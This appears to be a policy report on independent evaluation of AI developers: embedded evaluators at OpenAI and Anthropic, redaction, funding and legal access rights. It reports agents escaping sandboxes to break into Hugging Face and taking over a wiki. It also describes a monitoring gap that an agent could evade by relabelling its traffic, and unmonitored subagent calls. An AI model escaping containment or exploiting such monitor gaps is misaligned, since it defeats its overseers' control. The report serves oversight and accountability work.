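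| Transluce | Team members for six weeks from early December | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring? | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed provisionally on a second assessment, of the company's monitors.

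These evaluators can see a lot that outsiders previously couldn't. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for assessing key safety claims. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run and change its experiments as it learns more.

But the access is narrower than an employee's. Charnock and colleagues define the standard by comparison with staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. They recommend that evaluators get anything they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares it with them. In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what the company declined. The pilot also departs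 from the standard by restricting the assessors' contact with staff.

The narrower terms matter most for problems that nobody has thought to look for. For example, an employee could have heard from a colleague at lunch that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki, while an assessor whose brief was a single training run might never have come across it. But a small team is more likely to finish a defined task than a general search of a large company, so a narrow brief is a reasonable way to start if the evaluators can follow a lead beyond it.

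Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's commitment. OpenAI may be retreating to the Accord, which is the easier promise, or working up to Altman's. Transluce's agreement gives some support to the second possibility, because both sides intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

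### Apollo's complaint about scope

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. He also said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

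The dispute is easier to judge with Apollo's original plan in view. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely. In plain terms, they are:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developer;
- strong tests have found no tendency to do so;
- the model has never tried it during internal use;
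- monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI covers all four. Access to one part of one model's training would help with the first claim, but only for that model. It would provide hardly any evidence about the third, which has to be checked against records of what models did while staff used them.

OpenAI had announced that Apollo would have access to several models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour in the first of the assessment's two stages. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo was getting less than that. Nightingale, the AI safety group, reached a similar conclusion in a memo and considered the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". OpenAI may have planned to begin narrowly and widen the access later, as Chen's word "initial" suggests, but that would not explain a shortfall in the first stage.

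Outsiders can't yet tell whether Meinke's description is accurate. OpenAI and Apollo could settle much of this by publishing the agreed scope and a list of the models and records Apollo's team can open. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it did not join expecting full access. The talks were continuing when the dispute became public, and Apollo may yet get what it wants. If it doesn't, its reports should leave out the claims it can't assess or say plainly that it could not assess them.

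### Choosing the scope, methods, length and timing

A dispute like this is less likely if both sides agree on the main terms before the evaluators arrive. The September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, sets out the choices, four of which determine what evaluators can find.

**Scope.** Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine at least three areas of a developer's own use of AI. Evaluators should check whether monitors cover AI agents' important activity and whether staff follow up the alerts. They should test the restrictions on agents, including whether agents can get around them. They should also assess the models' alignment from early training onwards.

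The four briefs in OpenAI's pilot fit the first and last of these areas fairly well. None clearly includes trying to break out of the company's sandboxes, although the Hugging Face break-in began with agents doing that. OpenAI may have had the sandboxes checked another way since July. If not, testing them would be a sensible task to add.

Evaluators inside a company can work with infrastructure, such as monitoring systems and training environments. They can also talk to people through interviews, demonstrations and meetings, and read documents such as agents' logs and incident reports. These sources are most useful together. An evaluator who had only a document stating that someone reviews every serious alert within an hour would probably report that the procedure was sound. The logs would show how long reviews really took, and the person on the night shift could explain any delays.

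**Length.** An assessment can run for a fixed period, for as long as the work requires, or continuously. Fixed periods, such as Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks, are easiest to plan. But the developer will keep changing its models and permissions after the evaluators leave, so Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment. It also lets evaluators check whether a fix still works months later.

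Few organisations are qualified to do continuous evaluation, and it takes up a lot of their staff's time. Staff who spend a year inside one developer are not testing other companies' models. As an interim measure, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular reviews of flexible length, with follow-up after particular events, but they don't regard this as an equal substitute.

**Timing.** If the developer chooses the date of a review, it can pick a quiet month or tidy up first. Regular dates stop it from picking a quiet month, but it can still tidy up. A review can also follow an event, such as a serious incident or a major change to a model, or evaluators can arrive unannounced. Unannounced visits protect best against tidying up, but they are hard to arrange at a company where every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. Resident evaluators largely avoid this difficulty because they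 are already there and can check last night's alerts at any time.

### Lessons from banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues also point to onsite inspection in nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing. These precedents weaken the objection that a company can't give outsiders access to its most sensitive systems. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for instance, the bank has to provide secure offices and a lockable room, and the inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them.

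The same precedents show that some restrictions are normal. The European Central Bank sets the scope and timetable of its inspections in advance. Nuclear plants escort visitors through protected areas. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared sites. States can refuse individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. OpenAI's right to approve each of Transluce's embedded staff is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith.

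Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for public bodies with a legal basis for access, and a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their questions. METR, Apollo and the other evaluators, by contrast, are at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary access may also penalise the more open companies, since a developer that stays closed avoids the legal and reputational risks of granting access.

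### Who is missing

Every organisation in OpenAI's pilot is technical, which is understandable given the questions they are asking. A nurse or a union official would be unlikely to find a hole in a system for monitoring AI agents, and each additional visitor adds some risk of a leak. Anthropic's first requirement for evaluators is expertise in assessing what frontier models can do, including how tests can go wrong. Very few people outside a small group of organisations would meet that requirement.

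The group is so small that METR has taken part in all the main engagements of 2026, at both companies. METR may well be the best choice each time. But if its staff share a mistaken assumption, it could affect the reviews of both developers, and nobody else would have seen enough to notice. This danger follows from Longino's argument about shared assumptions. Charnock and colleagues suggest involving several organisations as the work broadens, mainly to cover more kinds of expertise. Including some that don't usually work with METR would also bring in people who may question its assumptions.

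Hugging Face would add a different kind of knowledge, because it is a technical company that another company's agents have broken into. Its staff know which signs they noticed, how long it took to find someone to call, and what information would have helped. These questions also matter to other companies whose systems an escaped agent might reach, but none of them has a formal part in OpenAI's pilot.

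The pilot does not cover the effects of chatbots on the people who talk to them, because all four assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. But some of the most important evidence about those effects is also inside the company, including the records needed to investigate the reports of harm that followed the April 2025 changes to ChatGPT.

An embedded assessment would suit this question well. A clinical psychologist and a statistician could work at OpenAI for a couple of months, with a technical evaluator to help them use its systems. They could analyse the records without taking any conversation out of the building. Users and their relatives could help define distress beforehand without entering the company.

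## Agreeing terms on independence, redaction and publication

A psychologist and a statistician with every record they wanted could still produce a misleading report, without anyone lying, if OpenAI had picked them, paid them, set their question and edited the result. The developer and its reviewers usually settle these matters in a contract before the reviewers see any evidence.

### How a developer can influence an honest review

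Experts are concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). This choice can affect a report's conclusion even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten honest evaluators would read the same ambiguous records, and seven would call the risk high while three would call it low. A developer that knew their earlier work could invite one of the three, and readers would never hear from the other seven.

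Payment adds a second pressure, since an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees risks its income whenever it reports bad news. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. A large consultancy can afford to lose one fee, which gives it some protection, but it may also hope to win other business from the same client.

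Evaluators can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models. METR says it uses company-provided access and tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would lose some of its tools as well as access to the models it evaluates.

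A developer can also ask reviewers a narrow question that it expects them to answer in its favor. Reviewers may correctly find no deception in one released model, but readers may still take that result as a verdict on the whole company. A narrow question does little harm if the report states its limits next to the conclusion. OpenAI's own definition of a safety claim would require this. Constantin reports that, under this definition, a claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, along with its assumptions and limits.

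Editing can mislead readers without making any sentence false. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic was summarising its own report, but a developer with the right to edit a reviewer's report could create the same impression by cutting one number.

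### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's promise of employee-like access, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the terms that would make such access credible. The forum is a coalition whose members include METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

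1. Evaluators are independent. No developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and no payment depends on what they find. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board promptly and without a filter. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
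4. Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

A developer could pay an evaluator a fixed fee and still meet the signatories' condition on independence, but the evaluator might soften its findings to win the next contract. Secure funding is meant to remove that temptation.

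Some signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, run evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in developers hosting more evaluators on better terms. But several of the conditions also go against evaluators' interests, especially the ban on other business with the companies they assess.

The signatories want such conditions standardised and enforced, and cite AEF-1, the forum's standard on minimum operating conditions, as an example. The forum counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a Transluce evaluation concerning mental health and SecureBio's principles as early uses. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI. If evaluators describe their terms the same way, readers can compare two reports and see which developer had more control. But an evaluator can accurately describe bad terms, so readers still have to examine the terms themselves.

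### OpenAI's pilot against the conditions

Transluce published its terms for the OpenAI pilot in enough detail to compare them with the letter.

| Term | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI | Comparison with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | No payment to Transluce or its staff. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. | Meets the condition on payment |
| Approval of staff | OpenAI approves each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. | The letter has no rule on this |
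| More access | Transluce can ask and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish the requests and the answers. | Short of a privileged employee's access, but open about the gap |
| Redaction | OpenAI sees the report early and can request cuts to intellectual property and "other non-public information". | Much broader than the letter's list of protected interests |
| Internal-only models | Transluce cannot publish results about them. | Conflicts with public release of findings |
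| Access to the board | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take concerns to it directly. | Largely meets the condition |
| Saying what is missing | Transluce can say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. | Helps with transparency, but doesn't replace the evidence |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious departure. Transluce will test at least one such model, and if it found severe deception there, it could tell the committee but not the public. Readers will know about the ban but not whether it hid a serious problem. OpenAI could reduce the harm by letting Transluce publish the results if the model is later released, or by letting it state now how many serious findings it has had to leave out.

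The redaction term is broad because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. OpenAI may use it sparingly, and Transluce has editorial control over the rest of the report. Disputes over cuts go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. All of them work for OpenAI or sit on its foundation's board, so no outside party can settle a dispute.

Transluce's listed terms include no protection against retaliation, though the full agreement may include it. Apollo's terms add the attestation rule for what employees say. Apollo can explain that rule publicly, which gives readers roughly the same warning as Transluce's right to say what affected its conclusions.

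### The negotiations that Reuters reported

In September Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

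*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites the Reuters story as saying that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position.

OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its work, because evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish. But firms new to its models need its approval before they publish, at least at first.

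The companies' replies confirm much of Reuters' story, though its sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the negotiation. A right to sign off a report is a form of editorial control, and a new firm is probably the least able to resist it. Anthropic's description of its older relationships doesn't fit every contract. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, yet Anthropic still had the right to veto the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October. They had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR, and they expected different terms in future.

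Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR's embedded team could publish its conclusions without a veto. Yet Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. It had cut nothing from the October review, though it could have blocked that review entirely.

The depth of access probably explains much of the difference. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document, while the November team had extensive internal data, which included much more that Anthropic might want to keep secret. Deeper access can give evaluators better evidence for their conclusions, but the public may see a smaller share of it.

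### The case for control and the case against it

The companies worry most that an evaluator will carry valuable knowledge to a rival. Reuters reports that both companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so a leaked training method could be very expensive. The measures under discussion included having a developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

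Staff would be less candid with a colleague watching, which could damage a review. A bar on working with more than one developer at once could also do damage. It seems reasonable for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn.

Evaluators can also reduce the risk with confidentiality policies. METR (2026) describes one with six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This protects against careless leaks, but someone who left for a rival would still remember what they had seen. The cooling-off period that Charnock and colleagues suggest would reduce that risk. It also covers jobs at the developer, so evaluators would be less tempted to please a future employer.

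Developers can reasonably ask for time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. During METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, the evaluator found that one monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid monitoring entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. Publishing the flaw before a fix would have shown a misbehaving agent how to evade monitoring.

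In the same pilot, METR found a bug that left calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Other flaws will take longer, but the delay in publishing should have a set limit. Otherwise a company could postpone an embarrassing report by leaving the flaw unfixed.

Evaluators need readers to believe them. If a developer can remove whatever it dislikes from a review, readers can't tell a favourable one from advertising, and the developer loses the credibility it hoped to gain. Cotra adds that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. Other researchers can improve a method only if they can see how it worked and where it failed.

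### When the secret is the evidence

A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that trade secrets and safety evidence can overlap, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Such overlap makes it harder to agree on narrow redaction rights.

For METR's November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. These data show how much progress Anthropic gets from its computers and staff, so redacting them to protect the company from rivals also removes the support for the finding.

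Some of METR's reasoning remained public after redaction. According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can argue about these published choices but not about the redacted evidence. METR warned that some redactions were hard even to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

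Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions private, because a developer that saw them could train its model on them. But without seeing them, the developer can't easily check that the test was fair. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for situations where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

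There are compromises between publishing a secret and deleting it. A report can give a range instead of an exact figure, or indicate which way the missing evidence points and how strongly. A second evaluator can read the full version and say whether the public one gives a fair impression. In reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) similarly read the unredacted report and discussed the redactions in the public version. Developers could also agree to release redacted evidence after a year or two, when most of it would be of little use to a rival.

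### Who receives the findings

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence and reasoning. Stating only that a review took place could be worse than disclosing nothing if people took it to mean the company had passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it accepts, give a timetable, and explain why it declined the others.

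An exit clause would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But the company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad, so an evaluator that accepts one should announce it at the start. Readers could then draw their own conclusions if no report appeared.

Small omissions can be hard to see even when companies can't veto a report. METR could publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without the four companies' approval, but Charnock and colleagues note that the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. A short label at each cut, such as "security" or "third-party data", would show readers where the evidence is limited.

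Publication may be too slow for an urgent problem, or impossible for a secret one, so evaluators also need someone to tell. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements:

- **No formal route.** The developer handles findings however it likes. METR's public account of its March pilot describes no formal process for the case where Anthropic refused to fix something.
- **A named senior employee**, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is accountable for the response but may lack the power or the will to impose a costly one.
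- **The board or another oversight body**, which helps only if it is independent of management and can compel action.
- **A government body**, for serious cases that the company has failed to address.

Charnock and colleagues would go through these people in order, starting with the senior employee. They acknowledge that developers may not accept the last step while reviews are voluntary. The contract should also preserve individual evaluators' right to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities, in case their own organisation stays silent to keep its access.

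### Funding that doesn't depend on the developer

METR relies on donations, so it doesn't have to worry about winning a client's next contract. But donors can have their own interests, especially if they hold shares in an AI company, so an evaluator should disclose its large donors. Donations may also be too small or unpredictable to pay for permanent teams at every major developer.

In a pooled scheme, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators. No company could then reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The scheme would fail if the developers controlled the body. Government funding avoids that danger but exposes evaluators to budget cuts and political pressure, and a government that uses the models itself may not want to hear that they are unsafe.

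Until such a scheme exists, a developer could make direct payment safer by paying the whole fee in advance, or by signing a multi-year contract that it can't cancel because of the findings. The contract should guarantee tokens and computing on the same terms, because otherwise the developer could easily punish an evaluator by cutting off its access, even if its pay is secure.

### A checklist for reading a published evaluation

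- Who chose the evaluator, and could the developer reject individual members of the team? On what grounds?
- Who paid? Look for free tokens, other contracts and shares as well as fees, and check whether the evaluator expects more work from the same developer.
- What exactly was the question? Compare it with the headline, and note any models or activities that the review left out.
- What did the evaluators ask for and not get? If the report doesn't mention any refusals, check whether they were free to mention them.
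- Could the developer veto the report, or only redact it? A veto matters even when the developer doesn't use it, because the evaluator knew about it while writing.
- What did the developer remove, and for what reason? "Security" is easier to accept when the report also explains what kind of weakness was involved.
- Would the conclusion survive without the hidden evidence? If not, treat it as the evaluator's judgement and give it as much weight as that evaluator's record deserves.
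- Was there a bar on reporting certain results, such as those about internal-only models? If so, their absence is not reassuring.
- Who saw the full version, and can they make the company act?
- Has the developer answered each recommendation, and has anyone checked the repairs?

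## Obtaining access through law or government, and working without permission

Even generous terms last only as long as the developer agrees to them. A developer can refuse an awkward request, narrow the next review, or not invite back an evaluator that has embarrassed it. The leading companies' safety policies allow this. As Charnock and colleagues point out, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", while OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers' control over access let them favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

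A reviewer who can't get a developer's consent may be able to use a law that compels the developer to cooperate. The main laws impose different requirements. A duty to publish gives everyone the developer's own account, and a duty to undergo an audit lets an outsider check that account. Only a right of access lets other people ask their own questions.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | From when | What it compels |
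|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with the main duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Publication |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 1 January 2027 | Publication |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Publication and an annual audit |
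| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it, for models with "systemic risk" | Published in July 2025; the legal duties behind it apply from 2 August 2025 | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Applications from 28 October 2025 | Data for vetted researchers |

### Duties to publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its approach to using third parties to assess them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer could apparently comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators.

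Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. This makes the published account more useful than ordinary publicity, because the developer may face a penalty if an insider or a leaked document later contradicts it. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they cut and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

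Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, by default every three months. Officials could therefore learn about a system like Anthropic's Model 2 long before the public could test it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or very large losses, so the takeover of the German wiki would probably not have counted.

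Legislators rewrote New York's law to resemble California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The bill text from the New York State Assembly (2026) shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and exempts the reports from public disclosure. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the original bill's requirement that large developers hire outside auditors. The state's Department of Financial Services can still consider extra reporting or publication rules, so it could ask for more detail about outside evaluations without a new law.

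### Audits in Illinois

Illinois kept the audit requirement that New York dropped. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the terms. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes.

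This is much stronger than access by consent, because a developer can't cancel the audit after a bad year. But the audit covers only compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, and developers write their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge once a year. An auditor could confirm that the test took place, but would have no clear duty to judge whether once a year was enough. An audit would be better at catching broken promises. If a framework stated that filters ran on all traffic, for example, an auditor with the deployment records might notice an exception like the one for Anthropic's contractors.

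The developer chooses the auditor and redacts the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who knows whether the redactions were fair.

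Finding good auditors may also be difficult. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. A discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee auditing organisations. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but developers would still choose among the licensed ones.

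### Outside evaluation under the EU code

Signatories to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally. The company also can't store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the model on the test.

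A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it has to treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for a failed search is understandable, given how few evaluators there are, but a company could offer such poor terms that nobody suitable applied. The regulator should therefore ask to see the advertisement.

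Signatories also promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They publish the selection criteria but choose the evaluators themselves. An evaluator has to know the relevant risk and be skilled at testing models. A virologist could qualify as part of a team, but a heavy user with years of experience probably couldn't.

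The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the EU's AI Act, but can show this another way. The EU's AI Office gets a signatory's full risk report. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

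### A right of access for researchers

None of these instruments lets a researcher choose a question and obtain a developer's records to answer it. The closest working example is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because a regulator decides who gets access under it.

A researcher applies through an official portal to a national regulator, either in their own country or in the one where the platform is established. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that the regulator in the platform's country makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data on the researcher's behalf.

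The vetting is demanding. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research organisation, be able to protect the data, and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks or the platform's efforts to reduce them. They must also publish their results free of charge. The regulator can end their access if they stop meeting these conditions.

Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but none had yet obtained data, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. A Commission official said the process was improving. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that one team filed on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the request nearly four months later on five of seven criteria. For example, the team had not proved its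 status as vetted researchers or said enough about its independence from commercial interests. Better guidance could prevent some such failures, but a delay that long would be a serious problem for AI research because the developer might have replaced the model before the data arrived.

Article 40 already covers some AI. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that it could apply to models that a very large platform offers as a feature, which might include products from Microsoft, Google and Meta. A separate chatbot would be covered only if the Commission designated it as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, the data would be more useful for studying effects on users than for finding out what an unreleased model can do. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a 2025 paper by several participants in an 18-month pilot of the process, calls for closing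 gaps in the rules, most urgently for large language models.

The rule on affiliation also limits who can request access. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that it may exclude people at organisations that also campaign. Yet *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, names workers and unions among those who need access to evaluate AI systems. Under Article 40, a union would usually need a university partner. That could work well if the union helped choose the question, but the university would hold the data and control the analysis.

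### What government testers can see

Governments can also review models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their access therefore also depends on consent, although a company has more reason to please a government than to please a charity.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes this access in unusual detail. OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models without the usual refusals, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of a user's session about half the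 time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers, which a private evaluator usually can't see. They are therefore well placed to check claims about dangerous capabilities. But their tests, like other outside tests, reveal little about how the developer uses the model internally.

### The unpublished US framework

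In June 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to create a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but had not published it by early September. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of those conversations. In September more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy protects the largest companies, which can prepare for rules that their competitors haven't read.

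It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Other developers may have concluded that refusing a review would be risky.

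If so, the government may be able to get access that no evaluator could negotiate. A secret government review adds a reviewer that doesn't need the developer's money and may know things the developer doesn't, but it hardly creates an extended peer community. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's account, people with a stake help to judge whether the evidence suits its purpose, and they can't do that without knowing what the review covers. For example, a patients' group can't object that the framework ignores chatbots' effects on mental health if the group can't find out whether it does. For the same reason, a secret review doesn't meet Longino's requirement of public standards.

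The government has the same reason as private evaluators to keep its test questions secret, and details of attacks could help criminals. But just as exam boards publish a syllabus without the questions, the White House could publish which risks the review covers, what access it requires, who takes part and what happens when a model does badly.

### Testing public products without permission

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and many important findings have come from people who did so without asking the developer. But developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher testing those safeguards can look just like someone misusing the model. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' enforcement could get researchers' accounts suspended, and that few companies had an adequate appeals process. NTIA adds that researchers may face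 legal claims over copyright, breach of contract or bypassing technical controls.

Practitioners outside universities face the same risk. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus report that Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and again after he opened a new account. Southen's knowledge of films made him a good reviewer of this problem, but the company could stop his work without responding to his findings.

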